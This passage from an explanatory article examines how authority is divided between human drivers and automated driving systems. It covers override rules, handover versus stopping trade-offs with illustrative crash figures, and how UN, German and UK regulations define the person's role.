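The evidence for the method is thin. Monkhouse carried out most of the case studies herself, on systems ranging from adaptive cruise control to automated lane keeping, and did another with engineers from the self-driving company Oxbotica. She calls the method a proof of concept that still needs testing with practising engineers. The case studies show that the method can be used, but not that it reduces crashes.

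### Who may override whom

Cars have overridden drivers for decades. Anti-lock brakes reduce the pressure on a locking wheel even if the driver keeps pushing the pedal, and stability control brakes individual wheels when a car starts to skid. Monkhouse describes both as taking over braking authority once the car becomes unstable. These systems cause little conflict with the driver because they respond to conditions that sensors measure well, and they usually help the car go where the driver is steering.

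Automatic emergency braking has the harder task of predicting a collision. It reverses the usual roles, because the machine supervises the driver. The same test applies, with p as the driver's error rate and r as the share of those errors the system corrects. If drivers err in one situation in 10,000 and the system corrects half of those errors, its false interventions must be rarer than about one in 20,000 situations. The system has a large advantage over a human supervisor, because its r does not fall when errors are years apart.

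Such a system can keep false interventions rare by waiting. *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe's rules for driver support, defines a collision as imminent when braking at less than 5 m/s² can no longer prevent it. At 80 km/h, that point is 49 metres from a stationary obstacle. Braking at 7 m/s² takes 35 metres, so a car that waited until the 49-metre point would still have about 0.6 seconds before it had to brake that hard. An attentive driver would normally have braked by then, so the car is less likely to interfere with someone who has the situation under control.

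It is harder to decide whether the driver or the car should take priority when the car brakes and the driver presses the accelerator. A driver who can always override the braking might do so in a panic, like the Volvo participant who woke up and pressed the wrong pedal. But if the driver can never override it, nobody can correct the car when it brakes for a shadow.

A partial override can reduce both problems. Suppose the driver at the blind bend can see 60 metres ahead. The car could let the driver accelerate, but only to 65 km/h until the road beyond the bend is in view. At that speed, a driver who takes two seconds to react and then brakes at 7 m/s² stops in just under 60 metres. If the warning is false, the limit delays the driver by a few seconds.

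The UN rules give the driver less authority as automation takes on more of the task. Under Regulation 171, a driver can override driver support with the brake, accelerator, steering or gears, and the system may never limit the driver's ability to intervene. Under Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping at Level 3, a driver can also take control, but the system may reduce or suppress an input that would cause an imminent collision. The new UN rules for automated driving go further. *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (Inside Global Tech, 2026), a law firm's account of the drafts, gives disabling the manual controls while the system is driving as an example of a safeguard against misuse.

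This order makes sense if the higher-level systems make fewer errors. A manufacturer that locks the controls prevents the driver's false interventions, but also prevents the driver from correcting the system's errors.

### Delaying the handback, or stopping instead

A car that is due to return control can keep driving until its monitoring system detects that the driver appears ready. A delay of a few seconds does little harm before a planned motorway exit. It is more dangerous when the driver grabs the wheel because of something the car has missed, since at 80 km/h the car travels another 22 metres each second. Delays are therefore better suited to handovers that the car initiates.

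The car could also stop without involving the driver. This avoids a bad takeover but may leave the car stationary in a traffic lane. Suppose one driver in 100 does not respond to a takeover request, and a car that nobody is driving always crashes. Suppose also that one in 100,000 successful handovers leads to a crash, as does one in 10,000 stops in the lane.

| What the car does at its limit (illustrative) | Crashes per 100,000 occasions |
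|---|---|
| Hands over whether or not the driver responds | About 1,000 |
| Always stops in the lane | 10 |
| Asks the driver, and stops only if there is no response | About 1.1 |

In this example, the driver is useful as a backup only because the car does not depend on them. If the car could always reach a safe lay-by, where only one stop in 200,000 led to a crash, stopping every time would be safer than asking the driver, but passengers would not accept it for long.

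Regulation 171 requires even a driver-support system to stop the car if the driver ignores repeated warnings. From 100 km/h, slowing at 2 m/s² takes 14 seconds and 193 metres. During the stop, nobody supervises the car, and its manufacturer did not design the system to operate unsupervised. This is still better than continuing at full speed with a sleeping driver, but it makes stopping safely a demanding task at Level 2 as well.

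### What the law asks of the person

The Vienna Convention on Road Traffic requires every moving vehicle to have a driver who can control it at all times. An amendment in force since July 2022 lets an automated driving system satisfy that requirement if it complies with national rules. Countries can therefore give the human driver a smaller role, and have done so in different ways.

| Rules | Person's role | Main duty | If the person does not respond | Status in late 2026 |
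|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 171, driver support | Driver | Watch the road and the system throughout | The car warns, then stops | In force since September 2024 |
| UN Regulation 157, automated lane keeping | Driver who may look away | Take over when asked | The car stops | In force since January 2021 |
| German Road Traffic Act, driverless vehicles | Technical supervisor | Assess manoeuvres the vehicle proposes, and switch it off if necessary | The vehicle stays in a minimal risk condition | In force since July 2021 |
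| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | User-in-charge | Take over when asked | The car must deal with the situation safely | Passed, but not yet fully in force |
| Draft UN Regulation 185, automated driving | Fallback user, or nobody | Take over when asked, if the feature needs a fallback user | The car brings itself to a safer state | Not yet in force |

Regulation 171 treats the driver as both a backup and a hazard. It keeps the driver responsible and relies on the driver to compensate where the system can't follow every country's traffic rules. But UNECE also warns that the better a system is, the less people will supervise it, so the car has to monitor whether their hands are on the wheel, their eyes are on the road, or both. UNECE acknowledges that this monitoring can't directly detect when a driver's mind is elsewhere. Manufacturers must also provide educational material, but authorities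 can't guarantee that people will read it.

An automated lane keeping system performs the driving task "instead of the driver" on motorway-type roads, according to *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles* by Britain's Vehicle Certification Agency. When the system issues a takeover request, the car must switch off anything on its built-in screens that is unrelated to driving, such as films, according to UNECE. The driver then has at least ten seconds to respond before the car begins a minimal risk manoeuvre. Amendments in force since January 2023 raised the maximum speed to 130 km/h and added lane changes, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022).

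Another amendment would give manufacturers more responsibility for traffic rules. In July 2026, industry groups proposed that makers of lane-keeping systems explain how their cars identify the rules in each territory and how they have tested the cars there. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026), a UN working party approved an amended version of the proposal. Drivers using driver-support systems are still largely responsible for knowing the rules themselves.

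Under German law, a driverless vehicle has a technical supervisor, a person outside the vehicle who doesn't have to watch it continuously. If the vehicle can't continue without breaking a traffic rule, it must put itself in a minimal risk condition and propose a manoeuvre, which the supervisor can approve. The vehicle must refuse a manoeuvre that would endanger people, even if the supervisor has approved it. The supervisor can also switch the vehicle off. This is a sensible division of authority, but as with the school bus in Austin, the vehicle can refuse a dangerous manoeuvre only if it detects the danger.

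Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the user-in-charge sits where they could control the car but is not its driver while an authorised system is engaged. They are not criminally responsible for how the car drives then, but still have duties such as insuring it. If they do not take over by the end of the transition period, they become responsible again. This gives them a reason to respond, but a sleeping user can't, so the Act also requires the car to cope safely if nobody takes over. A licensed operator must oversee the car on journeys without a user-in-charge. In 2025 the government said it aimed to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027.

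The new UN regulation on automated driving would apply to cars with or without a person as backup. The UN's vehicle standards forum adopted it in June 2026. UN News expected it to enter into force about a month later (*New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026), but the United Nations (2026) didn't notify countries of the draft until 30 July. The draft counts as adopted six months after that notice unless more than a fifth of the parties object, so the regulation can't enter into force before the end of January 2027.

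Manufacturers would have to show that their system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. This standard is stricter than matching the average driver, because the average includes people who drive drunk or half asleep, but it may still fall short of what the public wants. Monkhouse and colleagues cite research suggesting that people would reject self-driving technology that was only as safe as human drivers, but would tolerate it if it were four or five times safer.

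Proof would come mainly from audits, a documented safety argument and monitoring on the road, and less from tests with a fixed pass mark, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026). The treatment of the driver is therefore partly a matter of judgement, because an assessor will have to decide whether a manufacturer has assumed too much about who will take over and how quickly. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* (2026), an article by a vehicle security company, reports that for features that need a fallback user, the car must check that the person is ready before it transfers control.

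Guidance on how to interpret the rules is also unfinished. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) gives March 2027 as the date for its possible adoption. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* includes a suggestion that when someone such as a police officer is directing traffic, handing control to the fallback user could be an appropriate response. This would keep the person as a backup in one of the situations that are hardest for software to interpret.

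A parallel document, a global technical regulation, covers the United States, China and Canada but does not bind anyone directly. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each country is expected to begin its own process for adopting some or all of it, and to give written notice if it decides it cannot. American manufacturers could therefore face different rules at home and abroad about when a driver may take control.
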